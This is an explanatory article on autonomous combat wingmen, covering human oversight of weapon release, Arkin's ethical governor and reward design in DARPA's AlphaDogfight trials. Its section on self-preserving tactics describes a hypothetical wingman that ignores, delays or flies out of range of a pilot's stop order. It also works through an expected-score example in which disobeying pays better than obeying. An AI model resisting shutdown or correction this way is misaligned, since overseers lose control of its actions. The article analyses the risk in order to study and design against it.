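# Autonomous wingmen in combat: trust, human oversight and self-preserving tactics

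## What an autonomous wingman is, and what counts as a self-preserving tactic

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with a crewed one, takes tasks from a human and decides for itself how to carry them out. The US Air Force calls these aircraft collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs, and uses the same name for the programme that buys them. *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes them as large jets that may fight other aircraft, attack ground targets, scout or carry out electronic warfare, with software that takes direction from human pilots. Britain and NATO use the term "autonomous collaborative platforms" for much the same thing. Military writers use "crewed-uncrewed teaming" to mean a crew and one or more uncrewed aircraft working together on a mission.

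Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, call a system automatic if it gives a fixed response to a defined input, as a proximity fuse does, and remote if a human at a distance does the navigating and targeting. An autonomous system interprets its surroundings and picks actions that serve a programmed goal, without direct human control at the moment of decision. Real aircraft mix all three, and a commander who misjudges the mix will expect too much under jamming from an aircraft that depends on a radio link, or underrate the chance that an aircraft able to select targets will attack on its own. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* briefing places collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) well towards the autonomous end, since humans "battle manage" them in teams and do not fly them.

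These aircraft are often called attritable, which roughly means cheap enough to lose in combat when the mission justifies it, though their owners hope to recover and reuse them. The United States has no official definition of the term. Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), an essay by two researchers at the National Defense University, proposes that a loss is acceptable if industry can replace the aircraft as fast as combat uses them up. Its seven-level scale runs from single-use machines to irreplaceable national assets. Drone Wars UK's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* reports that the Royal Air Force uses three tiers and puts attritable aircraft in the middle one, where it expects them to survive but can accept losses.

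In 2023 Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, a senior US Air Force planner, called it a common misconception that CCAs were attritable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*. He expected long-lived, reusable aircraft, and said field commanders would decide when a task was worth a one-way trip. Tirpak's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* puts the price of the first CCAs at up to about $30 million each, which supports Jobe's view. At that price a commander may well send one into danger but will want it back, so its designers have a reason to give it some means of surviving.

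### Why air forces want them, and why critics object

Supporters of autonomous wingmen argue that a pilot can stay further back and send a machine into the most dangerous airspace. They also argue that wingmen could enlarge the US fleet, which has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because combat aircraft cost so much. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials have estimated a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) might cost a third as much as a crewed fighter. In 2023 an Air Force official spoke of eventually buying 1,000, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. The nearer goal is more than 150 before fiscal year 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026). More aircraft give an enemy's air defences more to shoot at, as NATO's air power centre, JAPCC, also argues in *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026).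 Supporters add that software may respond to a change in the battle faster than a human can. The argument for larger numbers depends on a low price, and the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, already wants the next batch to cost perhaps half as much.

Critics' first concern is that a wingman may behave in ways nobody predicted. Greg Search, a test pilot who has worked with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) of "machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected". Aircrews have traditionally treated a surprise as a malfunction and fixed it, and that habit would lead them to interrupt an aircraft that had found a better answer. Supervising a wingman would also add to the pilot's workload. Search likens the job to a dog handler's, but a pilot in combat would have to do it while flying a fighter and watching for threats. If a wingman attacks the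 wrong target, the blame could fall on the pilot who gave the task, the commander who approved the mission or the engineers who wrote the software. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the policy doesn't say what level is appropriate or who decides. An essay in Small Wars Journal also argues that leaders may go to war more readily when the losses are only machines.

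### One mission

In a hypothetical mission, a pilot flies a fighter towards a defended coast, with two autonomous wingmen some way ahead. The first carries one missile that homes in on radar transmissions and a jammer, which floods enemy radars with noise so they cannot pick out the pilot's aircraft. The second carries air-to-air missiles in case enemy fighters appear.

The pilot steers neither of them. Using a tablet in the cockpit, the pilot orders the first to jam the coastal radars from a set area until the fighter has passed, and the second to guard a patrol point. The Air Force calls such orders intent-based commands, meaning that they state what the human wants and leave the method open. Parts of this already exist. Military Aerospace's *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* describes a test in which a pilot in an F-35 used a tablet to send a flying MQ-20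 Avenger drone to new waypoints and through manoeuvres. The test showed that the drone received the orders and carried them out, but it could show little about a pilot's workload in the air because the F-35 stayed on the ground. A US Navy demonstration involved a task closer to the one described here. ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2026) reports that a virtual F/A-18 led two real uncrewed aircraft and directed them to defend patrol locations against simulated attackers.

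The software on each wingman carries out the order. It chooses the route, height and speed, keeps clear of the other aircraft and decides where to point the jammer. Aerospace Testing International explains in a report on AI-flown test flights that developers describe such an agent by two lists: the observation space, which is everything it perceives, and the action space, which is everything it may do. Much of a wingman's safety depends on the action space, because the software cannot fire a missile, however well it reasons, if firing is not on that list.

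Halfway through the mission, a coastal radar that had been sweeping the sky locks on to the jamming wingman, tracking it closely enough to guide a missile. If the battery is forty kilometres away and its missile averages a kilometre a second, the missile takes forty seconds to arrive. The pilot has that long to notice the warning, understand it and respond while flying another aircraft, whereas the wingman's software can react almost at once.

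Suppose the radio link fails at the same moment. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* sets out the settled practice for ordinary remotely piloted drones, in which the aircraft follows a pre-programmed procedure until the link returns or it can end the flight safely. Procedures differ between makers and operators, so even air traffic controllers have trouble predicting what a drone will do. The choice is harder in combat. If a wingman flies home when it loses contact, the enemy can easily remove it from the fight, but if it carries on, its orders may be out of date. Planners expect jamming, and the Mitchell Institute's *Disconnected by Design* (2025) suggests broadcasting orders one way into the battle area while nearby aircraft communicate with each other over weak, short-range, directional links that are hard to intercept. In the imagined mission,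 the pilot might lose touch with headquarters and still reach the wingmen.

Losing the communications link matters most when weapons are involved. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, requires a weapon system that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended to end it or get more input from an operator. Without a link, it can only end the engagement. An earlier version of the directive was more specific. If an uncrewed aircraft lost communications, its semi-autonomous weapons could not select and engage targets that an authorised human had not already selected.

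### Who decides to fire, and what the pilot relies on

Weapon release authority is the right to decide whether a weapon is fired at a particular target, such as whether the wingman fires its missile at the coastal radar. With a human in the loop, the pilot must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the wingman may begin an attack by itself while the pilot watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds a third arrangement, the human out of the loop, in which the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. US policy does not forbid this, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists as a myth the belief that the US requires a human to be in the loop at all times.

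The categories are less strict than their names suggest. The primer equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense definition, software in such a weapon may find targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type. So a pilot who marks the coastal radar as a target has selected it, but a pilot who tells the wingman to hit any missile radar that locks on has only named a type, leaving the wingman to select the target.

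A human on the loop has a different weakness, which is limited time to intervene. Forty seconds may be enough to stop a bad shot if the pilot is looking at the right screen and the link works, but otherwise the pilot has the authority to intervene without being able to use it.

Both arrangements depend on how far the pilot relies on the machine. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. A pilot might reasonably trust the wingman to hold its position but doubt its ability to tell a real radar from a decoy. Trust is too low when a pilot cancels a sound evasive turn because it looked odd. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists trust calibration among the field's unsolved problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues,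 2026) records it as a common objection to military software that advises on decisions. With a human in the loop, a busy pilot may press "approve" every time the tablet shows "hostile radar", and the approval then adds very little oversight.

### Four self-preserving tactics

A self-preserving tactic is any action whose purpose or learned effect is to keep the machine from being destroyed or stopped. The same action can count in one case and not in another. If the pilot had already assigned the coastal radar as a target, firing at it would not count, because the wingman would be doing its job, even though the shot also saved the wingman. If the radar locks on without any such order, the wingman might do one of four things.

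The wingman might evade the missile by turning across the radar beam, diving and releasing chaff, strips of metal that give the radar a false echo. If the wingman keeps jamming, or resumes within seconds, the pilot loses little and keeps a useful aircraft. But a hard turn can bring the wingman, or the missile chasing it, closer to the crewed fighter.

The wingman might break off its task and leave the pilot exposed. At first this could look exactly like evasion, but the wingman keeps going, the jamming stops and the radar can detect the fighter. The Air Force bought the aircraft to take risks in a pilot's place, and now the pilot bears the risk again. How bad this is depends on what staying would have achieved. If the missile was certain to hit, the jamming would have ended anyway, and the retreat deprived the pilot of at most a few seconds of cover. If the wingman had a fair chance of holding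 out until the fighter passed, the retreat did the pilot much more harm.

The wingman could also protect itself by firing at the radar. This may help the pilot too, because the same radar could threaten the fighter next. But missile batteries usually have crews, so the wingman could kill people to save an aircraft with nobody aboard. The software may also have mistaken a neutral or friendly radar for a hostile one, or the pilot may have had orders to avoid starting a fight.

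The last tactic is to resist a human order that would stop the wingman. Suppose the pilot sees that it is heading for the wrong place and tells it to abandon the task. The wingman ignores the order, delays, or flies out of radio range so that the order never arrives. This is the most serious of the four tactics, even if no one gets hurt, because the machine is protecting itself against its own side. It would also be hard to recognise, since from the cockpit a wingman that disregards an order looks the same as one with a broken receiver.

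### Where such tactics come from

Engineers can write a tactic into the wingman's software as a rule, such as turning and releasing chaff whenever its receiver detects a lock-on. People can read and test such a rule before the flight and add conditions, for instance that the wingman must never stop jamming while a crewed aircraft is within the radar's range. But as with other software, the aircraft will also follow the rule in situations its author never thought of.

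An agent can also learn a tactic through reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, repeating whatever raises its score. The formula that sets the score is called the reward function. If it deducts points when the agent is shot down, the agent will learn ways to avoid being shot down, which may include staying out of the fight. The engineers who wrote the reward function did not choose that tactic and may see it for the first time in a simulator.

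The remaining source of self-preserving tactics is the task itself. A destroyed machine cannot finish its task, so a machine that plans ahead has a reason to survive whatever the task is, even without a survival rule or points for survival. In an example with invented figures, a wingman's only score is 1 for completing the jamming and 0 for failing. It has a 30 per cent chance of finishing if it holds its course and 60 per cent if it evades first and then resumes, so it evades. If the pilot then orders it to stop and come home, obeying scores 0 while carrying on still has an expected score of 0.6. The same calculation that led it to evade, a sensible choice, now favours disobeying the pilot.

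For that to happen in a real aircraft, the software would have to foresee how a stop order affects its score and have some way of avoiding the order. Software that only matches approved manoeuvres to a pilot's commands, as the MQ-20's appears to, has little ability to do either. Designers can also change the scoring, for example by scoring a task that the pilot cancels as highly as one the wingman completes, but they must then make sure that the wingman does not gain by getting its harder tasks cancelled. Simply leaving survival out will not work. Even without the rule about lock-ons and the penalty for being shot down, a wingman that plans ahead will still have a reason to stay in the air, because it needs to finish its task.

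## The argument that an expendable machine can hold its fire

A wingman that plans ahead has a reason to preserve itself, but its designers can decide how much weight self-preservation gets against other goals. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since 2007 that it should get very little in armed robots. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is hostile may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, go closer or let the other side fire first, because waiting too long would at worst wreck the machine.

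In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists an expendable machine's ability to hold its fire as the first of six reasons why robots might one day behave better in battle than soldiers. Robots may also carry better sensors, combine information faster and feel no fear or anger. They could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit their expectations, and they could report misconduct by the people around them. Arkin discussed reporting misconduct again in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020).

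Unlike the other arguments, the argument about self-preservation depends only on what the designers decide to value, not on better sensors or faster computers. A wingman also needs to survive to finish its task, which makes that decision harder to carry through.

Arkin's case also depends on how badly people behave. He cites a 2006 US Army Surgeon General's report on soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent admitted mistreating noncombatants and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. But these were ground troops living among civilians, and the evidence Arkin cites about fighter pilots suggests the opposite. In one study of the Korean War, half the F-86 pilots never fired their guns, so danger had not made them quick to shoot, whatever held them back.

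### A definition and an opinion survey

Arkin's own definition of an autonomous armed robot allows for one that kills to protect itself. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina describe a robot that makes its own decisions about lethal force, without a human's consent at that moment, either to support a mission or "for the robot's own self-preservation". They were describing what such a machine might do, not recommending it. Still, the definition shows that a robot is expendable only if its owners choose to treat it that way. The same robot might hold its fire or kill to save itself, depending on how much they value it.

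The two researchers then asked people what they would accept. The definition they gave respondents left out self-preservation and described only a robot making decisions "consistent with its mission", including lethal ones. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a robot that kills to save itself.

Moshkina and Arkin report the survey's results in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They tested the questions on 20 people, then recruited participants through robotics newsletters and conferences, online discussion groups and press articles. They also wrote to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. When the survey closed in October 2007, 517 people had responded, and 430 had answered enough questions to be counted. Each person judged a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. A randomly chosen group saw them in reverse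 order in case the order affected the answers.

| Respondents who found the use acceptable (per cent) | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six military roles | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| Reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 |
| Average over four situations that involve taking life | 68 | 56 | 33 |

Acceptance of robots fell as soldiers gave up more control to them, and it fell most for roles that bring robots close to civilians. Two thirds of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59 per cent thought a robot could rightly refuse an unethical order. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77 per cent would hold senior commanders significantly responsible, 71 per cent the designer and 41 per cent the robot. Arkin considers it an advantage to leave fear out of robots,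 but more than a third of respondents thought fear could be useful in an ethical military robot.

Saving civilian lives is central to Arkin's case, and 53 per cent of respondents saw it as a significant benefit of robots, but 67 per cent saw a significant danger of robots putting civilians at risk. The respondents should have been sympathetic to robots, since just over half had done robotics research, 86 per cent had a positive attitude to robots and 89 per cent were men. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledge that respondents selected themselves and do not represent the public, so the percentages are a poor guide to what voters would accept. The drop from soldier to autonomous robot is more informative, because the same people judged both.

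### The ethical governor

Arkin proposed to protect civilians with software he calls an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, where it can block an attack. Arkin described the design in a 2007 technical report. Its abstract, reproduced in lemonodor's blog post *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008), describes a system for keeping a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and how its units may use force.

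By 2009 Arkin and his colleagues had a prototype of the governor running on a simulated drone. They set the drone's control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside an area where it was permitted to attack.

The drone's perception software first labels the group as enemy soldiers and gives the label a certainty score. Commanders set the minimum score before the mission. If the score is too low, the governor rules out an attack, although the drone may manoeuvre for a better look. Expendability would help here because getting a better look usually means going closer.

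If the number is high enough, the governor turns the sensor data, map and mission orders into simple logical statements, such as "the target is in the permitted area" and "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these with two stored sets of rules. One contains prohibitions from the laws of war, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The other contains the mission's rules of engagement, which may forbid an attack or require one.

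The governor checks the prohibitions first. In the funeral test it finds one against attacking cultural property, which covers the cemetery, so it blocks the attack and reports the reason. If no prohibition had applied, it would still have needed an obligation, meaning a rule that requires the drone to engage such targets, before allowing the attack. UNODA (2017), a collection of papers from the UN's disarmament office, includes Arkin's summary, in which the obligation must come from a human commander. Without that obligation, the drone holds its fire even when the law would let it shoot.

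A second test put an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. The attack broke no prohibition, and the mission's rules required the drone to engage convoys. The governor then searched for the combination of weapon and release point that would do the least harm, and compared that harm with a table of how much the target's importance could justify. It chose a 500-pound bomb, released where it would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor therefore allows civilian deaths within a limit that people have set beforehand. Its estimate of harm includes damage to buildings and casualties, including friendly ones, but not the loss of the drone.

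The tests showed that software can apply such rules in the right order when given a correct description of the scene. The simulation supplied the identifications, so the tests could not show whether a real drone would describe the scene correctly. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research. The weapon data were also hypothetical.

The governor also affects which orders a robot obeys. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin concludes that robots must be able to refuse orders they judge unethical. A wingman that refuses to shoot leaves the pilot free to find another way, whereas the wingman that ignores a pilot's command to abandon its task takes away the pilot's control. Designers could let a wingman decline orders to fire and still make it obey every order to stop, though a mistaken refusal to fire could leave the pilot without help in a fight.

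### How certain the machine must be

The governor leaves commanders to choose the minimum certainty. The value of the machine can affect that choice, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Four quantities matter:

- *h* is the probability that a contact, such as an unidentified aircraft, is hostile.
- *k* is the probability that a hostile contact destroys the machine if the machine spares it.
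- *C* is the value that designers or commanders put on the machine.
- *W* is the cost of killing an innocent person, in the same units as *C*.

If the machine holds its fire, its expected loss is *h·k·C*. If it fires, the expected cost is the chance of having shot an innocent person multiplied by *W*. Looking only at the machine's survival, firing pays when

*h·k·C* > (1 − *h*)·*W*, or equivalently *h* > *W* / (*W* + *k·C*).

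Suppose *k* = 0.5 and *W* = 100. If the machine's value, *C*, is 1, it fires only when *h* is above 0.995. If *C* is 20, the threshold falls to 0.909. If *C* is 0, the left side of the first inequality is always zero, so the machine never fires to protect itself.

A contact that is 95 per cent likely to be hostile falls between the two thresholds. For the cheap machine, the expected loss is 0.475 from holding fire and 5 from firing, so it waits. The valuable machine has the same sensors and evidence, but its expected loss from holding fire is 9.5, so it shoots. Over a hundred such contacts, the valuable machine's policy would kill about five innocent people and save roughly 47 aircraft.

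This comparison leaves out evasion. Suppose turning away cuts the chance of destruction from 0.5 to 0.1. The valuable machine's threshold for firing then rises from 0.909 to 0.980, so it holds its fire against the contact it would otherwise have shot. A wingman that evades well has less reason to shoot, so a self-preserving tactic can sometimes protect bystanders as well as the aircraft.

Setting *C* to 0 also removes only one motive for firing, because an escort still has a pilot to protect. If a hostile contact has a 20 per cent chance of killing the pilot, and the pilot's life counts for as much as an innocent person's, even a wingman assigned no value should fire when the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds 0.833. Arkin's argument works best for a robot operating alone. A wingman flying ahead of a crewed fighter may still have a strong reason to shoot early, whether or not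 the law gives it a right to fire in self-defence.

### Time for the pilot to check

In a newer argument, the pilot, rather than the machine, holds fire. *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), a Lieber Institute essay by the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan, uses the example of Fury, an autonomous wingman that Anduril is developing for the US Air Force. Fury could fly ahead, setting off enemy radars and drawing missiles that the pilot would otherwise have to dodge. The pilot would then have time to compare sensor readings, look for civilians and, if necessary, call off the attack.

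Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires such checks. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians, do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize incidental harm. They must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and cancel or suspend the attack if new information casts doubt on it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Khachatryan notes that it accepts the same standard through customary law and its Law of War Manual.

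Article 57 requires diligence but not success. The level of diligence required depends on what the attacker can feasibly do with the information reasonably available, so a pilot with three seconds to decide is required to check less than a pilot with thirty. Khachatryan derives an "accountability paradox" from this. If wingmen give pilots more time and a clearer picture, the law will require more of those pilots, and a mistake that was once excusable may become a failure of care. An investigator could ask whether the pilot understood the wingman's confidence figures or should have overridden a doubtful identification.

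The formula for the machine also applies to a pilot, with the pilot's life replacing the aircraft. If sparing a hostile contact carries a 50 per cent chance of death, a pilot who values an innocent person's life as much as their own fires only when the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds 0.667. If a wingman draws the fire and cuts the risk to 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.952, so the pilot can wait for stronger evidence before firing.

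An expendable wingman makes it easier to hold fire only if it doesn't retreat when missiles are fired at it. Arkin argues that a machine can hold its own fire if its owners will accept its loss, while Khachatryan argues that such a machine lets the pilot hold fire. Khachatryan does not treat this benefit as established and wants those who claim it to demonstrate it in realistic trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic.

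### When the machine is too valuable to lose

Both arguments are harder to accept when a wingman can cost up to about $30 million, and an air force will guard its wingmen more closely as it loses more of them in a war. William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, points out in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015) that an enemy could capture a lost machine and copy it, which would make the loss more serious.

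The value of *C* in the software need not match the aircraft's purchase price. Engineers could set it close to zero for decisions to fire, while commanders still keep the aircraft away from pointless risks. I see no technical obstacle to this in Arkin's design, whose estimate of harm already ignores the drone. But someone has to insist on it despite the pressure to bring expensive aircraft home, and penalizing the machine in training for being shot down could teach it to give its own survival more weight.

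### When the machine is wrong about the target

Waiting helps only if another look brings better information. Suppose the recognition software reports 99.9 per cent certainty about a class of contacts of which only 90 per cent are hostile. Even the cheap machine, with its threshold of 0.995, would fire at all of them, and one in ten of its targets would not be hostile. Its ability to wait would not help, because the reported certainty is already above the threshold. Arkin includes the difficulty of telling targets apart in his own list of objections, and in the UN collection he judged that ethical software for the battlefield was probably a decade or two away.

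Arkin defended the research in an exchange with Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch in the December 2015 issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Goose argued for a ban in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, partly because he believed such weapons cross an ethical line. Arkin (2015) replied that a ban would be premature and called for a moratorium. He described the present level of civilian casualties as "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argued that robots could take far more risk on civilians' behalf than soldiers can.

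Arkin's claim was narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. He wanted robots used only for specialised missions, or in intense wars between states where they would meet few civilians, and always alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them. He would also have accepted a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian deaths. That concession would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if it made fewer mistakes.

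Air combat over open sea comes closer to Arkin's conditions than a street patrol does, but civilians may still be present. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin attributes the disaster partly to scenario fulfilment among the crew. Fleischman blames automation bias and an error in how the patrol's ships combined their radar data. The two explanations are compatible, since a false reading can create an expectation that a crew under stress then confirms.

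The same combination could waste the time that a wingman gains for its pilot. Khachatryan warns that a pilot may trust a wingman's target identifications because it has been good at absorbing threats, which is a different skill. A pilot who spends the extra thirty seconds simply accepting what the screen shows has checked nothing, but may still be legally expected to have taken the care that thirty seconds allows. Khachatryan proposes tests in which the system deliberately misidentifies a target to see how the operator responds, overrides that work quickly enough under jamming, and tamper-evident records of what the pilot saw.

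### When losses are cheap

Even with restraint in each encounter, more people could be killed overall if governments fought more often. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 69 per cent of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start, and only 5 per cent thought they would make them harder. Fleischman shares this worry and cites the invasion of Iraq as a case in which confidence in superior technology made it easier to go to war.

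Yet Fleischman also repeats an example that supports Arkin. During the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect their pilots, and from that height aircrews bombed a convoy of refugees they had mistaken for Serbian tanks. An uncrewed aircraft could have flown lower to look. Fleischman sees the advantages of these weapons as also their disadvantages, because risking a machine instead of a pilot makes both a closer look and war less dangerous for the side using it.

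Arandjelović takes the opposite view in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, arguing that lethal robots could lead to fewer and less deadly wars. The survey cannot settle the question because it records what a self-selected group expected in 2007. The question matters because an increase in the number of wars could outweigh a reduction in deaths per war. If robots halved the number of innocent people killed in each conflict but governments fought three times as many conflicts, the total killed would rise by half.

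The effect might first appear in decisions well short of war. A commander who would never send a pilot to provoke the radar crews on a disputed coast might send an autonomous wingman, and the crews would then have to decide whether to shoot.

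## How simulated air combat trains agents to attack or to escape

Commanders decide whether to send a wingman towards hostile radars, but its response to an approaching missile depends largely on its training. Engineers do much of that training in simulators, where an agent can lose millions of aircraft without hurting anyone. How they score kills and losses affects which risks the agent will take.

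### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighters. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes the contest as preparation for Air Combat Evolution, a programme to automate air combat and build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams, from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, had spent less than a year training their agents. The agents competed in dogfights, in which two aircraft manoeuvre for a shot within sight of each other.

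*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the format of the trials and the agent the team built for Lockheed Martin. On the first day, the agents fought opponents from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which had also developed the simulator. On the second day, every team fought every other team 20 times. The best four entered a knockout on the third day and could also fight an experienced F-16 pilot in a best-of-five match.

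An aircraft automatically damaged its opponent whenever it pointed its nose at it from 500 to 3,000 feet away, within a cone only a degree or two wide. Damage built up faster at closer range. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw. The agents had no trigger, so the contest tested flying and aiming but not the decision to shoot. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, this meant developers did not have to teach an agent when to fire, a skill for which training data is scarce.

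Falco, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, won. Heron told Janes that it had used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to choosing tactics. Falco trained for about five weeks, on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 agents with different reward functions and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, thought this variety had prepared it for any opponent, including the human.

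The human pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco beat him 5–0. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the Navy commander counts 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. That count probably explains the score of 15–0 in CNAS's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023).

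Falco won by turning straight towards its opponent, firing as the two aircraft closed head-on and veering away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training must stay 500 feet apart and may not take head-on gunshots, because they could hit each other or fly into the debris of an aircraft they had just destroyed. The Navy commander estimates that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to aim, shoot and avoid the other aircraft. Falco found this tactic in training, and CNAS points out that nobody programmed it to attack this way.

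### Did Falco try to survive?

The Center for Public Integrity says the AI attacked this way because it has no instinct for self-preservation, and the Navy commander makes a similar point. But Falco did avoid the dangers that could lose it a fight. Bell recalled that in earlier trials Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations. The company then trained its agents specifically to avoid this. In the last fight, Banger dived towards the minimum altitude, hoping Falco would follow him too low, but Falco stayed above the limit and won. Falco also kept out of Banger's gunsight throughout all five fights.

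The rules did not penalize passing within 100 feet of another aircraft, and Falco did so freely. It had learned to avoid the losses that the contest counted. A designer who wanted it to avoid collisions as well would have had to penalize near misses.

The simulator also gave Falco the advantage of constant, exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes is never available in real combat. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) adds that the organisers could give only part of this information to Banger, who saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* lists other things the test left out, including missiles, radar, wingmen, other threats and concern about fuel, but defends leaving them out because a simple test makes it easier to see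 what caused the result.

Some of the differences favoured Banger. He felt none of the force of a 9 g turn, which in a real cockpit would have taken much of his strength and attention. Unlike the agents, he could also learn between fights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he survived longer with each round.

Neither side could die in the simulation. A real pilot flying head-on at Falco would have to weigh the chance of being killed and might turn away sooner or refuse the pass, so the 5–0 score is weak evidence of how a real fight would go. It does show that an agent with no pilot aboard can use a kind of attack that people have good reason to avoid. Banger said afterwards that he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. Arkin argued that an expendable machine can risk holding its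 fire, but Banger's remark shows that its owners could also use it for more dangerous attacks.

### Lockheed Martin's three ways of fighting

Lockheed Martin's agent finished second to Falco and also beat the F-16 pilot 5–0. Its published reward functions show how a modest change in scoring makes an agent bolder or more careful. Pope and colleagues trained three policies, which are learned rules for choosing an action in each situation. Each could fight a whole engagement in its own style, and a fourth policy switched between them.

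The rewards depend mainly on two angles. The track angle measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, so it is zero when the agent aims straight at the opponent. The adverse angle measures where the agent is around the opponent, from zero directly behind its tail to 180 degrees directly in front of its nose.

The control-zone policy is trained to reach a position behind the opponent where the opponent cannot shake it off. It gains points for keeping both angles small, closing in from behind and getting the opponent in its gunsight. It loses points for being in the opponent's gunsight, flying too low or coming so close behind the opponent that it may overshoot. The term for relative position is worth about +1 when the agent is behind the opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 when the opponent is behind the agent. Meeting the opponent head-on also scores about −1, so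 this term discourages the kind of pass that Falco preferred.

For the other two policies, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, Pope and colleagues replaced that term with a penalty that depends only on the track angle, so aiming at the opponent from the front scores as well as aiming from behind. Both shooters learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. Their rewards also contain no penalty for coming too close.

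The shooters differ in how much range matters to them. With perfect aim, the formulas give roughly these values for each moment in which one aircraft has the other in its gunsight:

| | Points for a shot at 1,500 feet | Cost of receiving one at 1,500 feet | Points for a shot at 2,500 feet | Cost of receiving one at 2,500 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive shooter | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Conservative shooter | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

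The aggressive shooter goes for close shots, which do the most damage, even if they leave it open to a counterattack. The conservative shooter gives equal weight to close and distant shots, so it will hold a position that scores slowly. It also tries harder than the aggressive shooter to evade distant fire. Neither gives much more weight to its own survival than to destroying the opponent. They behave differently because those weights vary with range in different ways.

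The selector chooses one of the three policies 10 times a second, and the chosen policy moves the controls 50 times a second. Pope and colleagues froze the three policies before training the selector, so that they would not change while it learned to use them. The selector earns points for getting the opponent in its gunsight and loses them for being in the opponent's, with smaller penalties for poor aim and low flying. In tests, the aggressive shooter did better from head-to-head starts and the control-zone policy did better when neither side began with an advantage, so the selector could do better by switching between them.

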